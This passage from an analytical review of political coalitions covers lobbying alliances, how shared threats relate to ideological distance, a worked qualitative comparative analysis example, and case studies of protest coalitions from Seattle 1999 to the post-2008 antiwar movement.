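Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, tested this reasoning with interviews and a statistical model of each group's decision. About 69 percent of the active organizations in the sample belonged to a coalition. The drawbacks of joining tended to outweigh the benefits when a group had a narrow interest in the issue or when its potential allies seemed to have little to contribute. The benefits appeared substantial when a group faced strong organized opposition or represented a cause rather than a material interest, or when the coalition included an organization others considered pivotal to success.

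Most of these results fit the inequality. Strong opponents lower a group's chance of winning alone, and weak allies add little to its chance of winning in a coalition. The finding about pivotal organizations is more surprising, because a powerful member improves the coalition's chances whether or not a smaller group joins, which should give the smaller group a reason to stay out. Perhaps groups join anyway to influence what the powerful member asks for, or to get its attention on later bills.

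*Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (2025) drew on a much larger survey, with answers from more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 American states. It also linked coalitions to powerful opposition, which was the best predictor of how many a group joined. The lobbyists joined coalitions more often to get a policy adopted than to stop one, whereas sociologists have more often attributed coalitions to threats than to opportunities. But lobbyists may spend more of their time on proposals they support. They would then join more coalitions of that kind even if threats made them more willing to cooperate.

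The political system also affects how useful a coalition is. *Networking vs. Allying* (Mahoney 2007) drew on interviews with 149 lobbyists on 47 policy issues in the United States and the European Union, and found that the European lobbyists formed formal coalitions at a much lower rate. Mahoney suggests that democratic accountability may explain the difference. Members of Congress face voters, so they have good reason to care how many kinds of people support a bill. Officials of the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, do not stand for election, so a long list of supporters may matter less to them. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm by comparing only two political systems, which differ in many other ways.

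The result also depends on counting formal coalitions. Jan Beyers and Iskander De Bruycker found that 55 percent of the lobbying organizations they studied in the EU belonged to a coalition of some kind. Estimates for the United States range from 7 percent, when researchers count formal coalitions on a single issue, to 90 percent, when they ask whether an organization ever uses coalitions as a strategy.

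*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, reviewed the political science research published from 1985 to 2023. It found 16 articles that tested why individual groups join coalitions. Those articles tested 77 hypotheses in total, and the evidence supported 57 of them.

| Hypothesis: groups are more likely to join when... | Supported | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| they are weak | 11 | 12 |
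| they are strong | 5 | 7 |
| the issue is prominent or contentious | 6 | 7 |
| their values or leaders' personalities favor cooperation | 6 | 7 |
| third parties can bring them together | 3 | 3 |
| they are politically close to their partners | 7 | 11 |
| they face more competition or other outside challenges | 10 | 16 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because one article can contribute several hypotheses and journals may prefer to publish positive results. But they show that both weak and strong groups have reasons to join. A weak group gains more from a partner's help, while a strong one can more easily spare the staff time. Pritoni and colleagues suggest that a group may need a minimum level of resources to join, however willing it is. This matches the sociologists' evidence that groups need help most when they are least able to seek it.

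Even groups that want different policies sometimes choose to cooperate. *Interest group competition and coalition formation* (Holyoke, 2009) models the choice facing lobbyists whose organizations compete. They have to represent their members and please legislators, and they can gain resources by forming a coalition instead of fighting each other. Holyoke tested the model with interviews on six issues that Congress took up between 1999 and 2002, and the results suggest that members have only limited power to constrain lobbyists. Staying out of a coalition can hurt a group because a legislator who is friendly with both rivals may resent having to choose between them, and both will need that legislator's help again.

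### Who does what in a Washington coalition

Some groups commit to more work than others when they join a coalition. Kevin Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999) divides members into core members who lead, specialists who contribute a particular skill or contact, and "tag-alongs" who do little beyond lending their names. Dwidar reports Hula's finding that groups with policy goals join to save money, shape proposals and define the debate. Others join to get inside information or to show publicly whose side they are on.

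These motives help explain who does the work. A group that cares strongly about a bill may become a core member because it wants control over the wording. A tag-along can satisfy its own supporters with almost no effort by appearing on the letterhead. The core members may still welcome it, since a longer list of names makes support look broader.

Most lobbying coalitions are informal and have no staff or budget of their own, according to SMACNA's *About Coalition Lobbying*, an explanation by an American trade association of how it works with others. An individual or group calls the meetings, and the members use their own employees to do the rest. In a coalition that supports a health bill, for example, they might divide the work like this:

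| Task | Member well placed to do it |
|---|---|
| Drafting the bill's wording and joint letters | A group with lawyers and policy experts |
| Counting votes | A group whose lobbyists regularly visit many congressional offices |
| Supplying letters from constituents | A group with many members in undecided legislators' districts |
| Talking to Republicans | A business association that Republican staff trust |
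| Talking to Democrats | A union or patients' group that Democratic staff trust |

These tasks depend on one another. The vote counter lists each legislator as a supporter, an opponent or undecided, and revises the list as other members report on their meetings. If six undecided legislators come from farming states, the coalition can ask a group with rural members to send letters to those six. If several of the six object to the same clause, the drafters can rewrite it.

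A larger coalition may also need a steering committee. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a review of research on what helps coalitions succeed, notes that such a committee can act without unanimous agreement. This makes cooperating easier, but members outside the committee give up more of their independence.

In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld (2017) measured how unevenly members share the work. They identified the 171 interest groups most active in American health policy in 2003, then asked a representative of each of 74 coalitions to name its leaders. The average coalition included 14 or 15 of these groups, but its representative named fewer than four as leaders. The average group belonged to about six of the coalitions and led one or two. Founding groups held 102 of the 271 leadership roles, so groups that join later often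 find others already in charge.

Members were more likely to be leaders in coalitions that combined groups close to Republicans with groups close to Democrats. To measure this mix, Heaney and Leifeld asked 95 congressional staff members from both parties which groups they dealt with regularly and found reliable. On a scale from about 1 to 10, each additional point of partisan diversity raised the odds that a member was a leader by about 30 percent. Groups may put more work into a mixed coalition because they think it has a better chance of winning. One trade association executive preferred bipartisan coalitions because the party in power changes over time.

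Heaney and Leifeld acknowledge that they measured recognition rather than hours worked. They relied on one person's account of each coalition, and members' contributions may be easier to notice when the members differ from one another. Groups that shared other coalitions with their partners were also more likely to lead, which supports the case for personal and organizational ties. But this result was statistically significant only when Heaney and Leifeld controlled for how many coalitions each group belonged to.

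### Belonging to several coalitions

Most groups belong to several coalitions, so joining one can change how useful the others are to a group. Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz studied 115 interest groups involved in the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003, which added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the American health insurance program for older and disabled people. They interviewed representatives of 102 of the groups and tested whether a group's influence rose with the number of coalitions it joined, the average size of those coalitions, or its position between other groups in the network.

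Only a group's position in the network had the expected effect on its influence. Groups gained influence when their coalition memberships gave them higher betweenness, which made them better placed to act as brokers. Joining ten coalitions with the same partners would therefore add less to a group's influence than joining two whose members rarely met.

However, a group cannot fully control its position. In *How Interest Groups Really Gain Influence*, Masket (2013) summarizes the study and points out that a group's path also depends on the alliances others form. A patients' group that connects doctors with insurers loses much of its advantage if the doctors and insurers join a coalition together. A group's influence may also come before its position, since coalitions that rarely deal with each other may both want a prominent group as a member.

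### How policy structure and tax law separate partners

Brian Obach (2010), in the collection *Strategic alliances*, examines how the structure of public policy and nonprofit tax law affect coalitions. Labor and environmental groups mostly deal with different officials, so a union's contacts on a labor committee may be of little use to an environmental group, which lowers the expected gain from working together. Those contacts become valuable when a bill has to pass through both labor and environmental committees, so separate policy arenas discourage routine cooperation more than cooperation on bills that involve both.

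U.S. federal law lets donors to public charities deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it bars the charities from contributing to candidates and limits how much they can spend on lobbying. *Diversity and Minority Interest Group Advocacy in Congress* (2019) notes that most organizations representing racial and ethnic minorities are public charities. Unions don't face the same limit on lobbying, and they can support candidates through political action committees (PACs), which raise money for elections.

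A union and a charity can lobby together for a bill, but the charity has to stay out if the coalition starts endorsing candidates who support the bill. A charity close to its lobbying limit may have to refuse to join even when it would gain a great deal. Tax rules can also divide organizations that already work together, as they did with the NAACP and its Legal Defense Fund.

Differences in legal status can also give groups a reason to cooperate. Dwidar cites Dara Strolovitch's finding that only 20 percent of social and economic justice organizations have a PAC, compared with 60 percent of mainstream interest groups. About lobbyists, she found that 25 percent of the justice organizations employ them, compared with 54 percent of the mainstream groups. A charity with good research but no lobbyists can supply evidence to a union that has lobbyists but no researchers, if both track which activities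 count as lobbying.

### Whether coalitions win

In August 2022, Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, a bipartisan coalition of about 40 organizations, defeated a proposed amendment to the Kansas constitution that would have allowed legislators to ban abortion. According to Dwidar, the coalition spent more than $6 million and won by a landslide in a state that Donald Trump had carried by nearly 15 points in 2020. But a single victory cannot show how the groups would have done separately.

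Studies that cover many issues disagree about whether coalitions are linked to policy success. Dwidar lists four that found no link or a negative one, and five that found a positive one. Pritoni and colleagues also call the results contradictory, and think the effect depends on the coalition's members, the issue and the institution it is trying to influence.

One objection to the positive findings is that groups may join coalitions that are likely to win anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that coalitions have no effect, and that groups win 70 percent of the time on 100 easy issues and 30 percent on 100 hard ones. If they form coalitions on 80 of the easy issues and 20 of the hard ones, coalitions win 62 percent of the time and lone groups win 38 percent. Coalitions look effective only because groups formed them more often on easy issues.

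The bias can also make coalitions seem less effective than they are. If groups form coalitions on 20 of the easy issues and 80 of the hard ones, coalitions win 38 percent of the time and look harmful. Groups do seem to seek partners when they face powerful opponents, and the Kansas groups joined a campaign whose prospects looked poor. Some of the negative findings may therefore underestimate what coalitions achieve.

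Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing coalitions with each other instead of with lone groups. Junk compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that united different kinds of interests, such as businesses and charities, were more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less successful on issues that attracted few.

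Junk explains the difference by weighing the benefits of a diverse coalition against the difficulty of reaching agreement within it. When many groups are active on an issue, politicians worry more about adopting a policy without broad support, and competition gives dissimilar partners a stronger incentive to overcome their disagreements. When few groups are active, politicians need less reassurance that a policy has broad support, but the partners still have to settle their differences. A business association and a charity might therefore do well to campaign together on a major climate bill but lobby separately on a technical rule.

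American evidence on technical rules is only partly consistent with this. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined comments that organizations co-signed on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions that contained different types of organization. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, as did coalitions working on issues that attracted little attention.

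The two studies don't directly contradict each other because they measured different things. Junk asked when diversity helps a coalition, while Dwidar's result about attention concerns the influence of coalitions in general. The officials also differ. Agency staff have to write workable rules, and on an obscure subject they may depend heavily on information from outside groups. Dwidar found that agencies did not favor bipartisan coalitions, as one would expect if partisan balance matters mainly to people who need votes. Heaney and Leifeld had predicted that agencies that face little electoral pressure would be indifferent to partisan balance.

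Dwidar's later book covers more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice in American national politics. Dwidar concludes that coalitions succeed consistently only when their members have diverse backgrounds and specialties and their structure helps them learn and adapt. The study is so large that a few famous victories are unlikely to have produced this result. But its size doesn't remove the objection about likely winners, because a proposal that is popular for other reasons will attract many kinds of organization and will also be more likely to pass.

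Researchers could test this better by asking legislative staff to estimate each proposal's chance of passing when it is introduced, before any group joins a coalition. They could then compare proposals with similar estimates that later attracted diverse coalitions, uniform coalitions or none.

### Belief as one cost among others

Political scientists and sociologists both find that strong opponents encourage cooperation, that groups seek partners who have what they lack, and that intermediaries help. They disagree most about differences in belief. Some sociologists treat these as a limit that no gain can overcome, while political scientists treat them as a drawback like any other, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

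Dwidar gives examples of partnerships that would be surprising under the stricter view. In 2018, environmental justice groups and oil industry associations together opposed a change to federal rules on the sale of gasoline with 15 percent ethanol, and they won. In 2020, business groups, religious organizations and Black Lives activists together persuaded Mississippi legislators to remove the Confederate battle emblem from the state flag. Pritoni and colleagues' review found mixed results for political closeness, which also suggests that similarity helps but is not essential.

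The disagreement may partly reflect which organizations each discipline studies. An oil association's members mainly want to know what a rule will cost them, and they may not mind who else opposes it. Someone who joined a protest group out of conviction may leave if it shares a platform with an oil company. The protest group could lose so many members that no realistic gain would outweigh the loss, and both theories would then predict the same decision.

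The theory that groups join a coalition when the expected benefits exceed the costs is hard to refute, because if a group stays out, a scholar can always conclude that it valued its independence more than anyone realized. To test the theory, researchers would need to estimate the costs and benefits before the group decides, for example by asking its lobbyists how much the bill matters, how they rate its chances and how many supporters they expect to lose by joining.

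The calculation also treats a group's aims as fixed, but working together can change them, as it did for the unions and environmental organizations in Obach's earlier research. An estimate of the benefits made before those groups first met would have left out victories they only later came to want.

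## Whether a common threat can overcome ideological distance

Groups with different beliefs may grow closer once they work together, but they need a reason to start, and a common threat is an obvious one. Some case studies describe threats that united divided groups, but the main systematic comparison of published cases found that threats did so only up to a point. Nella Van Dyke contributed to both sides of the argument through her campus study, which linked broad threats to cross-movement coalitions, and through the comparison, which she co-wrote. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much disagreement a threat can overcome.

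### Clinic closures in Cleveland

Class divided the National Organization for Women's chapters in and around Cleveland, Ohio. Van Dyke and Amos report Jo Reger's finding that the chapters united when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. Other groups in the city joined them in a coalition that crossed class lines. Van Dyke and Amos cite the case as evidence that threats can lead groups to set aside ideological or cultural differences.

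The case is good evidence about class but weaker evidence about belief, because the chapters already belonged to an organization that supported abortion rights. According to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *National Organization for Women (NOW)*, NOW's first attempt to organize in Cleveland faltered in 1968 when the organizer, Betty Boyer, and other members objected to the national organization's position on abortion. Boyer used the chapter's membership list to found a separate group, the Women's Equity Action League. NOW started again in 1970 without many of the people most likely to disagree about the clinics.

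The local NOW chapters also had plenty of contact with each other. By 1979, mergers had reduced them from five to two. The encyclopedia's *Cleveland Pro-Choice Action Committee* describes a group that defended clinics from demonstrators and worked with the abortion-rights group NARAL, the NOW chapters and a coalition of union women. Cleveland therefore had a threat, broad agreement on the issue and existing ties, so this single case can't show whether the threat alone would have been enough.

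### How qualitative comparative analysis works

The systematic comparison used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, consider it ideal for 10 to 50 cases, which are often too many for a researcher to keep in mind but too few for most statistical techniques. QCA does not measure how much each condition contributes by itself.

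The researcher collects cases in which the outcome, such as a coalition, was possible. In the simplest version, the researcher codes each condition as present or absent. A "fuzzy" version allows scores between 0 and 1, so two groups with fairly similar beliefs might score 0.7 for compatibility. The six cases below are invented.

| Invented case | Compatible beliefs | Common threat | Prior ties | Coalition |
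|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two river-protection groups facing a new dam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Two literacy charities in a quiet year | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A church network and a tenants' union facing mass evictions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. A fishing club and a nurses' union facing a waste incinerator | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Two animal-welfare groups that have never met, in a quiet year | Yes | No | No | No |
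| 6. A gun-control group and a gun owners' association facing limits on protest | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Next, the researcher sorts the cases into a truth table, which has a row for every possible combination of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows.

| Compatible beliefs | Common threat | Prior ties | Cases | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
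| Yes | Yes | No | None | Unknown |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 5 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 and 6 | Contradictory |
| No | Yes | No | 4 | No |
| No | No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | No | No | None | Unknown |

Cases 3 and 6 have the same codes but different outcomes, so the researcher has to look for a difference that the codes missed. The church network and the tenants' union in case 3 have different beliefs, but the two gun groups in case 6 have opposed ones. Adding "opposed beliefs" as a fourth condition, present only in case 6, removes the contradiction.

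The researcher can then eliminate conditions that make no difference. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in whether there was a threat, and both led to coalitions. Groups with compatible beliefs and prior ties therefore didn't need a threat. Cases 1 and 3 differ only in whether beliefs were compatible, so groups with a threat and prior ties didn't need compatible beliefs, as long as their beliefs were not opposed. That leaves two combinations that go with a coalition:

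- compatible beliefs and prior ties
- a common threat and prior ties, without opposed beliefs

Assumptions about the empty rows can change this result. If the researcher assumes that groups with prior ties, but neither compatible beliefs nor a threat, would also have formed a coalition, the result simplifies to prior ties without opposed beliefs. QCA software can make such assumptions to find the simplest answer, so the researcher has to judge whether they are plausible. This assumption is implausible because groups that share only prior ties have little reason to campaign together.

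A separate test for necessary conditions measures the share of coalitions that had each condition, known as its consistency. All three coalitions had prior ties, so ties score 1. Compatible beliefs and threats were each present in two of the three, so each scores 0.67. Rubinson and Ragin treat scores below 0.9 as a sign that a condition isn't necessary. But every coalition had at least one of these two conditions, so "compatible beliefs or a threat" also scores 1.

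That perfect score means little here, because the three cases without a coalition also had compatible beliefs or a threat. Researchers can detect this problem with a second score, coverage, which is the share of cases with the condition that also had the outcome. Three of the six cases with compatible beliefs or a threat ended in a coalition, so coverage is 0.5.

Rubinson and Ragin call QCA a descriptive technique. It can show which conditions occur together with coalitions, but researchers have to study individual cases to find out whether those conditions caused the coalitions.

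### What the comparison found

In McCammon and Van Dyke's (2010) comparison, every coalition had either aligned ideologies or a threat to the movement's goals, so partners whose ideologies were not aligned needed a threat to form one. Aligned ideologies were the most common route to a coalition, and according to Van Dyke and Amos they were sometimes enough on their own.

Whittier reports that a shared threat could lead organizations to form a coalition by activating their existing ties, but not when their ideologies differed substantially. Social ties also helped movements cooperate when their beliefs neither matched nor conflicted.

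These results suggest that groups with aligned beliefs can unite without a threat, while groups that differ moderately need both a threat and people who know each other. Groups that differ greatly stay apart even under threat. Cleveland fits this pattern because the chapters had ties and agreed about abortion. Reger's study contradicts the comparison only if class division is treated as the same thing as ideological distance.

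Some lobbying coalitions fit less well. In 2018, environmental justice groups and oil industry associations, which disagree about a great deal, together opposed a proposed change to gasoline rules. This could be interpreted as a threat overcoming a large ideological distance, or as cooperation between groups that were close on the only question that mattered to the coalition. The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether researchers measure distance across all the groups' beliefs or only on the issue at hand.

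### Coalitions that never formed

Scholars write more often about coalitions that formed than about invitations that groups declined. For example, Climate Advocacy Lab's *MRXC Blueprint 2.0 Report* (2025) analyzes five multiracial, cross-class climate coalitions and recommends attention to trust, clarity and resources, among other things. The report offers practical advice based on experience, but it doesn't cover failed attempts, so it can't show whether these qualities set the successful coalitions apart.

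The lack of failed cases does the most damage to McCammon and Van Dyke's finding that aligned beliefs were sometimes sufficient for a coalition to form. To test that finding, a researcher has to look for groups that had aligned beliefs but did not form a coalition, and scholars rarely write about such groups.

Suppose 40 pairs of groups have aligned beliefs and 10 of them form coalitions. Scholars write about eight of those 10 pairs and only two of the other 30. In the published record, 80 percent of pairs with aligned beliefs formed coalitions, although the true figure is 25 percent. Rubinson and Ragin suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a combination sufficient when the cases are organizations or other collective bodies, so aligned beliefs would just meet that minimum.

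The finding that a coalition needs either aligned beliefs or a threat is tested only on coalitions, so leaving out cases where none formed can't disprove it. But the omission can make the finding seem more informative than it is. *Realists and Idealists in QCA* notes that a necessary condition can be an either/or statement and that scholars have developed criteria for when a claim of necessity is meaningful. Most movements can point to something that threatens their goals, so groups that never cooperated may meet the condition just as often.

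The finding that threats don't unite very different groups is more reliable. More failed attempts between such groups would only strengthen it, so the risk is that scholars have missed successful ones. They have probably missed few, since alliances between opponents attract scholarly interest. But scholars may also decide that such an alliance isn't a coalition, as Whittier does with the antipornography campaigners. If they exclude every alliance of this kind, the finding partly reflects how they define a coalition.

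### Judging distance and threat from other people's accounts

McCammon and Van Dyke had to code beliefs and threats from other researchers' accounts. Those researchers usually knew that a coalition had formed, so they may have described the partners as closer in ideology, or the threat as greater, than they had seemed beforehand.

Jeffrey Haydu's study of the clean food campaign, published two years after the comparison, shows how much the coding can matter. The farmers, temperance women and consumers had different reasons for wanting clean food. A coder could record their beliefs as aligned because they wanted the same thing, or as not aligned because they disagreed about why. In the second case, the farmers' fear of Eastern big business could count as the threat. The campaign would then support the either/or finding under both codings, but the choice of coding could change the estimate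 of how often threats bring together groups that disagree.

Coders can also disagree about whether there was a threat. Van Dyke and Amos list a study of Kefaya, an Egyptian reform movement, among those in which threats led to coalitions. Yet *Saying "Enough"* (Clarke 2012) argues that authoritarian rule can make opposition coalitions easier to form when the state experiences a political opening, partly because an authoritarian state gives its opponents simple goals they can all accept. A coder could reasonably record Kefaya as a response to a threat, an opening or both.

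Activists themselves may disagree about a threat. Peck (2018) examined reproductive rights activism between 1977 and 1989, including how white feminists interpreted threats from the right and how this affected their efforts to work multiracially. One group might respond to a hostile law by looking for new partners, while another might decide it was the wrong time to change its message. A coder who recorded only the law would treat both groups as being in the same position.

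Clear categories would help with some of these problems. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, distinguishes several structural forms of threat. Two coders could separately apply such a list to event descriptions that omit whether a coalition followed. If they often disagreed, the finding about threats would be less reliable. Coders could judge ideological distance in the same way, using statements the groups published before they had any contact.

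Studies also need more than a yes-or-no measure of ideological distance. Rubinson and Ragin point out that a person who isn't elderly isn't necessarily young. Similarly, groups without aligned beliefs don't necessarily have opposed ones. A single "not aligned" category would mix groups that a threat might unite with groups that it probably wouldn't.

### Mostly American and left-wing cases

Van Dyke and Amos's table of coalition studies has about 100 entries. Sixteen are listed under women's and reproductive rights and only seven under the conservative right, including Whittier's study of feminists and conservatives. Van Dyke and Amos note that there are few studies of right-wing coalitions and say it is unknown whether the same factors influence these coalitions. Many of the essays in the collection that contains the comparison also concern the United States, but others cover Britain, the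 former East Germany, East Asia and Latin America.

A common threat could have different effects outside the United States. In an authoritarian state, groups that disagree about almost everything may all want fair elections, a goal that would hardly set them apart in a democracy. A comparison based mainly on American cases could therefore underestimate how much ideological distance a threat can overcome.

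Right-wing movements might be more or less tolerant of differences than left-wing ones. Owens, Cunningham and Ward (2015) draw on the theory that threat and competition are necessary but not sufficient for mobilization in their study of the Ku Klux Klan. This is similar to what McCammon and Van Dyke found about partners with different beliefs, but the Klan study examines how one movement recruited and organized, not how separate organizations joined forces.

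The American movement against abortion would be a better test. In the 1970s it brought together Catholics, Protestants and Jews, as well as liberals and conservatives, who opposed legal abortion for a range of reasons. The coalition broke apart in the 1980s. Its partners were far apart on politics and religion in general but close on abortion from the start, so whether they overcame ideological distance depends on which disagreements count as distance.

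Some research includes organizations or governments that could have joined a coalition but did not. The 2025 survey of American state lobbyists covered all kinds of interest groups and linked coalitions to powerful opposition. However, the number of coalitions a group has joined doesn't measure how different its partners were. *Moving beyond coal* (2019) used qualitative comparative analysis on 38 countries to test why governments join an alliance to phase out coal power. It considered identity as well as material costs, and noted that most signatories burned little or no coal. Researchers can list every country without first knowing which ones joined, but doing the same for protest groups is much harder.

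### A study that could settle the dispute

A better study would start with organizations instead of coalitions. *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism* (Andrews and Edwards 2005) surveyed the population of local environmental organizations in North Carolina. Researchers could do the same for several movements in one state, including conservative ones, and pair each organization with others that could plausibly work with it. They would measure each pair's beliefs and ties at the start, then record threats, invitations, refusals and joint campaigns over several years.

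The important comparison, at each level of ideological distance, is between pairs of organizations that face a common threat and pairs that don't. The invented figures below show how many of 100 pairs would campaign together if a threat could overcome any distance, and how many would if distance set a firm limit.

| Beliefs | No threat | Threat, if it can overcome any distance | Threat, if distance sets a limit |
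|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Different but not opposed | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Opposed | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The two theories predict the same results for the first two rows, so a study of moderately different groups, such as the Cleveland chapters, can't distinguish between them. Only a study of opposed pairs can, and researchers have studied those pairs least.

Comparing threats of different sizes would help test the political scientists' view that disagreement is a drawback that can be outweighed. If they are right, opposed groups should begin to cooperate once the threat is large enough, but if ideological distance sets a firm limit, even a very serious threat should not lead them to cooperate.

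The study would need many pairs of opposed organizations, because a small sample could contain no coalitions even if such pairs occasionally cooperate. If 3 percent of them cooperated under threat, a sample of 100 pairs would still contain no coalitions about one time in 20. To rule out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, researchers would need to find no coalitions among about 300 pairs. Twenty-five organizations can form 300 pairs, but each organization would appear in 24 of them, so one stubborn leader could account for many of the refusals. Researchers would do better to study more organizations and use fewer pairs from each.

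## Why some coalitions end with one event and others last

A threat can bring groups together for one march, but once it passes, they may have little reason to meet again. Van Dyke and Amos conclude that the conditions that help coalitions form, such as threats, resources and compatible beliefs, also affect how long they last. Their survival also depends on qualities that develop only as partners work together, such as trust and commitment to the coalition.

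Tarrow (2005), in *The New Transnational Activism*, classifies coalitions by how long they last and how much they ask of their members.

| | Low involvement | High involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-term** | Instrumental coalition | Event coalition |
| **Long-term** | Federation | Campaign coalition |

Groups form an instrumental coalition when they co-sign a comment on a proposed rule and then go their own ways. An event coalition, such as the one behind the London march, requires a lot of work, but only for a short time. Members of a federation may stay affiliated for decades while mostly running their own programs. A campaign coalition requires its members to keep working together until they win or give up.

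Levi and Murphy distinguish only between event coalitions and enduring ones, which would include both federations and campaign coalitions. Tarrow usefully separates the two. A federation may survive simply because its members rarely have to decide anything together, so its age is poor evidence that they cooperate well.

### Separate plans in Seattle

In late 1999, between 50,000 and 100,000 people protested at the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle. In *Global Justice Protesters Respond to the September 11th Terrorist Attacks*, Gillham and Edwards describe a network of several coalitions that shared information but followed separate plans. Unions, religious groups and mainstream environmental organizations held marches and rallies. The more radical Direct Action Network organized the civil disobedience that shut down the first day of trade talks.

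The mainstream unions and environmental groups kept their distance from the Direct Action Network, but both sides worked with Public Citizen, an advocacy organization founded by Ralph Nader, so it could act as a broker. Because the plans were separate, a union could join the protests without endorsing a blockade. Dissent's *Not Your Parents' Protest* credits the participants with a spirit of mutual support that activists have rarely matched since.

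Murphy and Pfaff (2005), in *Thinking Locally, Acting Globally?*, found that conventional national interest groups contributed far more to the Seattle protests than transnational movement organizations. Such groups have their own programs to return to, which may be one reason the protests did not produce a single permanent organization.

The contacts and methods outlasted the event. Activists used similar structures, with a changing membership, for protests in Washington in April 2000 that drew at least 20,000 people. Over time the network had fewer coordinating coalitions, but these included more mainstream organizations and pushed aside groups that would not renounce vandalism. A series of event coalitions can therefore develop some features of an enduring one.

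### Washington after September 11

By 2001, the network was planning ten days of protest around the autumn meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington. Its coalition, the Mobilization for Global Justice, had elaborate rules. Sponsors and small groups of activists each sent a delegate to a weekly council, which decided by consensus. Another 14 working groups handled tasks such as fundraising. Members did not have to endorse every event. The AFL-CIO, for example, sponsored a legal rally but not the civil disobedience planned for the same day.

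Leaders had scheduled a press conference for 11 a.m. on September 11 to present the coalition's demands. They canceled it after that morning's terrorist attacks. The next day the AFL-CIO, whose unions lost 634 members in the attacks, decided to withdraw from the protests and put its resources into disaster relief. The large organizations agreed to keep any withdrawals quiet until September 17 so that the whole coalition could meet first. But the AFL-CIO's president announced its withdrawal on September 14, and Friends of the Earth, Oxfam, the Sierra Club and Greenpeace quickly followed.

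About 150 people attended an emergency meeting on September 15. They withdrew the coalition's support from the main demonstrations but kept it for a prayer vigil and a series of workshops. They also decided that the coalition couldn't formally endorse the peace marches other groups were planning, because there was no time to consult its sponsors around the world about the change of purpose. The consensus rules had protected members from commitments they disliked, but now made it hard for the coalition to agree on a new task within days.

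The attacks threatened the members' reputations more than their shared goals. Gillham and Edwards argue that mainstream groups risked losing credibility with policymakers if they kept protesting, while radical groups risked looking co-opted if they stopped. Two organizations that were not radical, Essential Action and Global Exchange, also stayed fully involved. Gillham and Edwards attribute this to secure funding and to ties with the Green Party, which made the two groups less dependent on Democratic politicians. This explanation is plausible, but none of the six leaders they interviewed came from either organization.

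The World Bank and the IMF also canceled their meetings, so the protesters lost their target. That alone might have ended the coalition, even in a friendlier political climate.

### The antiwar coalition after 2008

The coalition against the Iraq War also lost members after a political change, although this one seemed to favor its cause. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan summary of Heaney and Rojas's research, gives figures from their surveys at 27 protests. Between January 2009, when Barack Obama became president, and that November, the share of demonstrators who were Democrats fell from 37 to 19 percent, while the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent.

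Attendance had also fallen, from more than 100,000 people at the largest protest in the study, in January 2007, to only hundreds at protests by October 2009, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011). United for Peace and Justice, the movement's broadest coalition, broke up. In February 2010 its steering committee told members that it would become a network of member organizations, which is closer to Tarrow's federation than to a campaign coalition.

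Heaney and Rojas trace the decline to the Democrats' election victories. According to their later book, as quoted by ZNetwork, movement leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days after Democrats won Congress in 2006, just when those leaders were best placed to pressure it.

The survey figures suggest that Democrats weren't the only ones who left. Suppose 1,000 people had marched in January 2009, in the proportions the surveys found. If only Democrats had stayed away, until they made up 19 percent of the crowd, about 780 marchers would have remained. Third-party members would have been about 21 percent of them, not the 34 percent the surveys found. Either third-party members turned out in greater numbers or many people who belonged to neither group also left. The second seems more likely because the protests were shrinking, although different events may also have attracted different crowds.

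The activists who remained also became more hostile to Obama. According to Heaney and Rojas's article in Good Authority, the change in who attended does not fully explain this hostility. Any Democrats who returned would therefore have found a less welcoming movement. Rojas now advises peace activists to avoid close alignment with one party and to prepare for long campaigns. A coalition with supporters in both parties would be less likely to lose so many of them after one election, but would probably be harder to build.

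Some of the relationships behind a coalition survive its end. After United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER split, existing networks limited the damage, and groups outside the quarrel gained chances to act as brokers, according to *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*.

### A network that depended on its unions

The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, long enough for its members to build trust and take up each other's issues. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Brian Obach argued in a 1999 study that the support staff and means of communication unions provided were pivotal to the network's survival. When the unions provided less, the network collapsed.

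Ideological differences and poor communication also contributed. These causes are hard to separate because staff who arrange meetings and pass on messages also help partners clear up misunderstandings. Members may have disagreed no more than before but had fewer chances to settle disputes.

The case also shows the danger of relying on one set of partners for basic work. If the environmental groups had paid for some of the staff, the network might have survived the unions' cuts. But they may not have had the money, in which case the unions' generosity both kept the network going for so long and made it fragile.

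### How the Boston coalition held together

The coalition against the Boston disease laboratory began in 2003 and was still active in 2009, although it had deep social divisions from the start. Boston University's medical campus planned to build the laboratory in Roxbury, a poor and largely African American neighborhood, to study some of the world's most dangerous pathogens. Roxbury activists saw the plan as environmental racism. Most of the peace activists who joined them were white, middle-class and from outside the neighborhood, and many saw the laboratory as part of a military buildup. The coalition listed 58 groups, but only eight to ten led its work.

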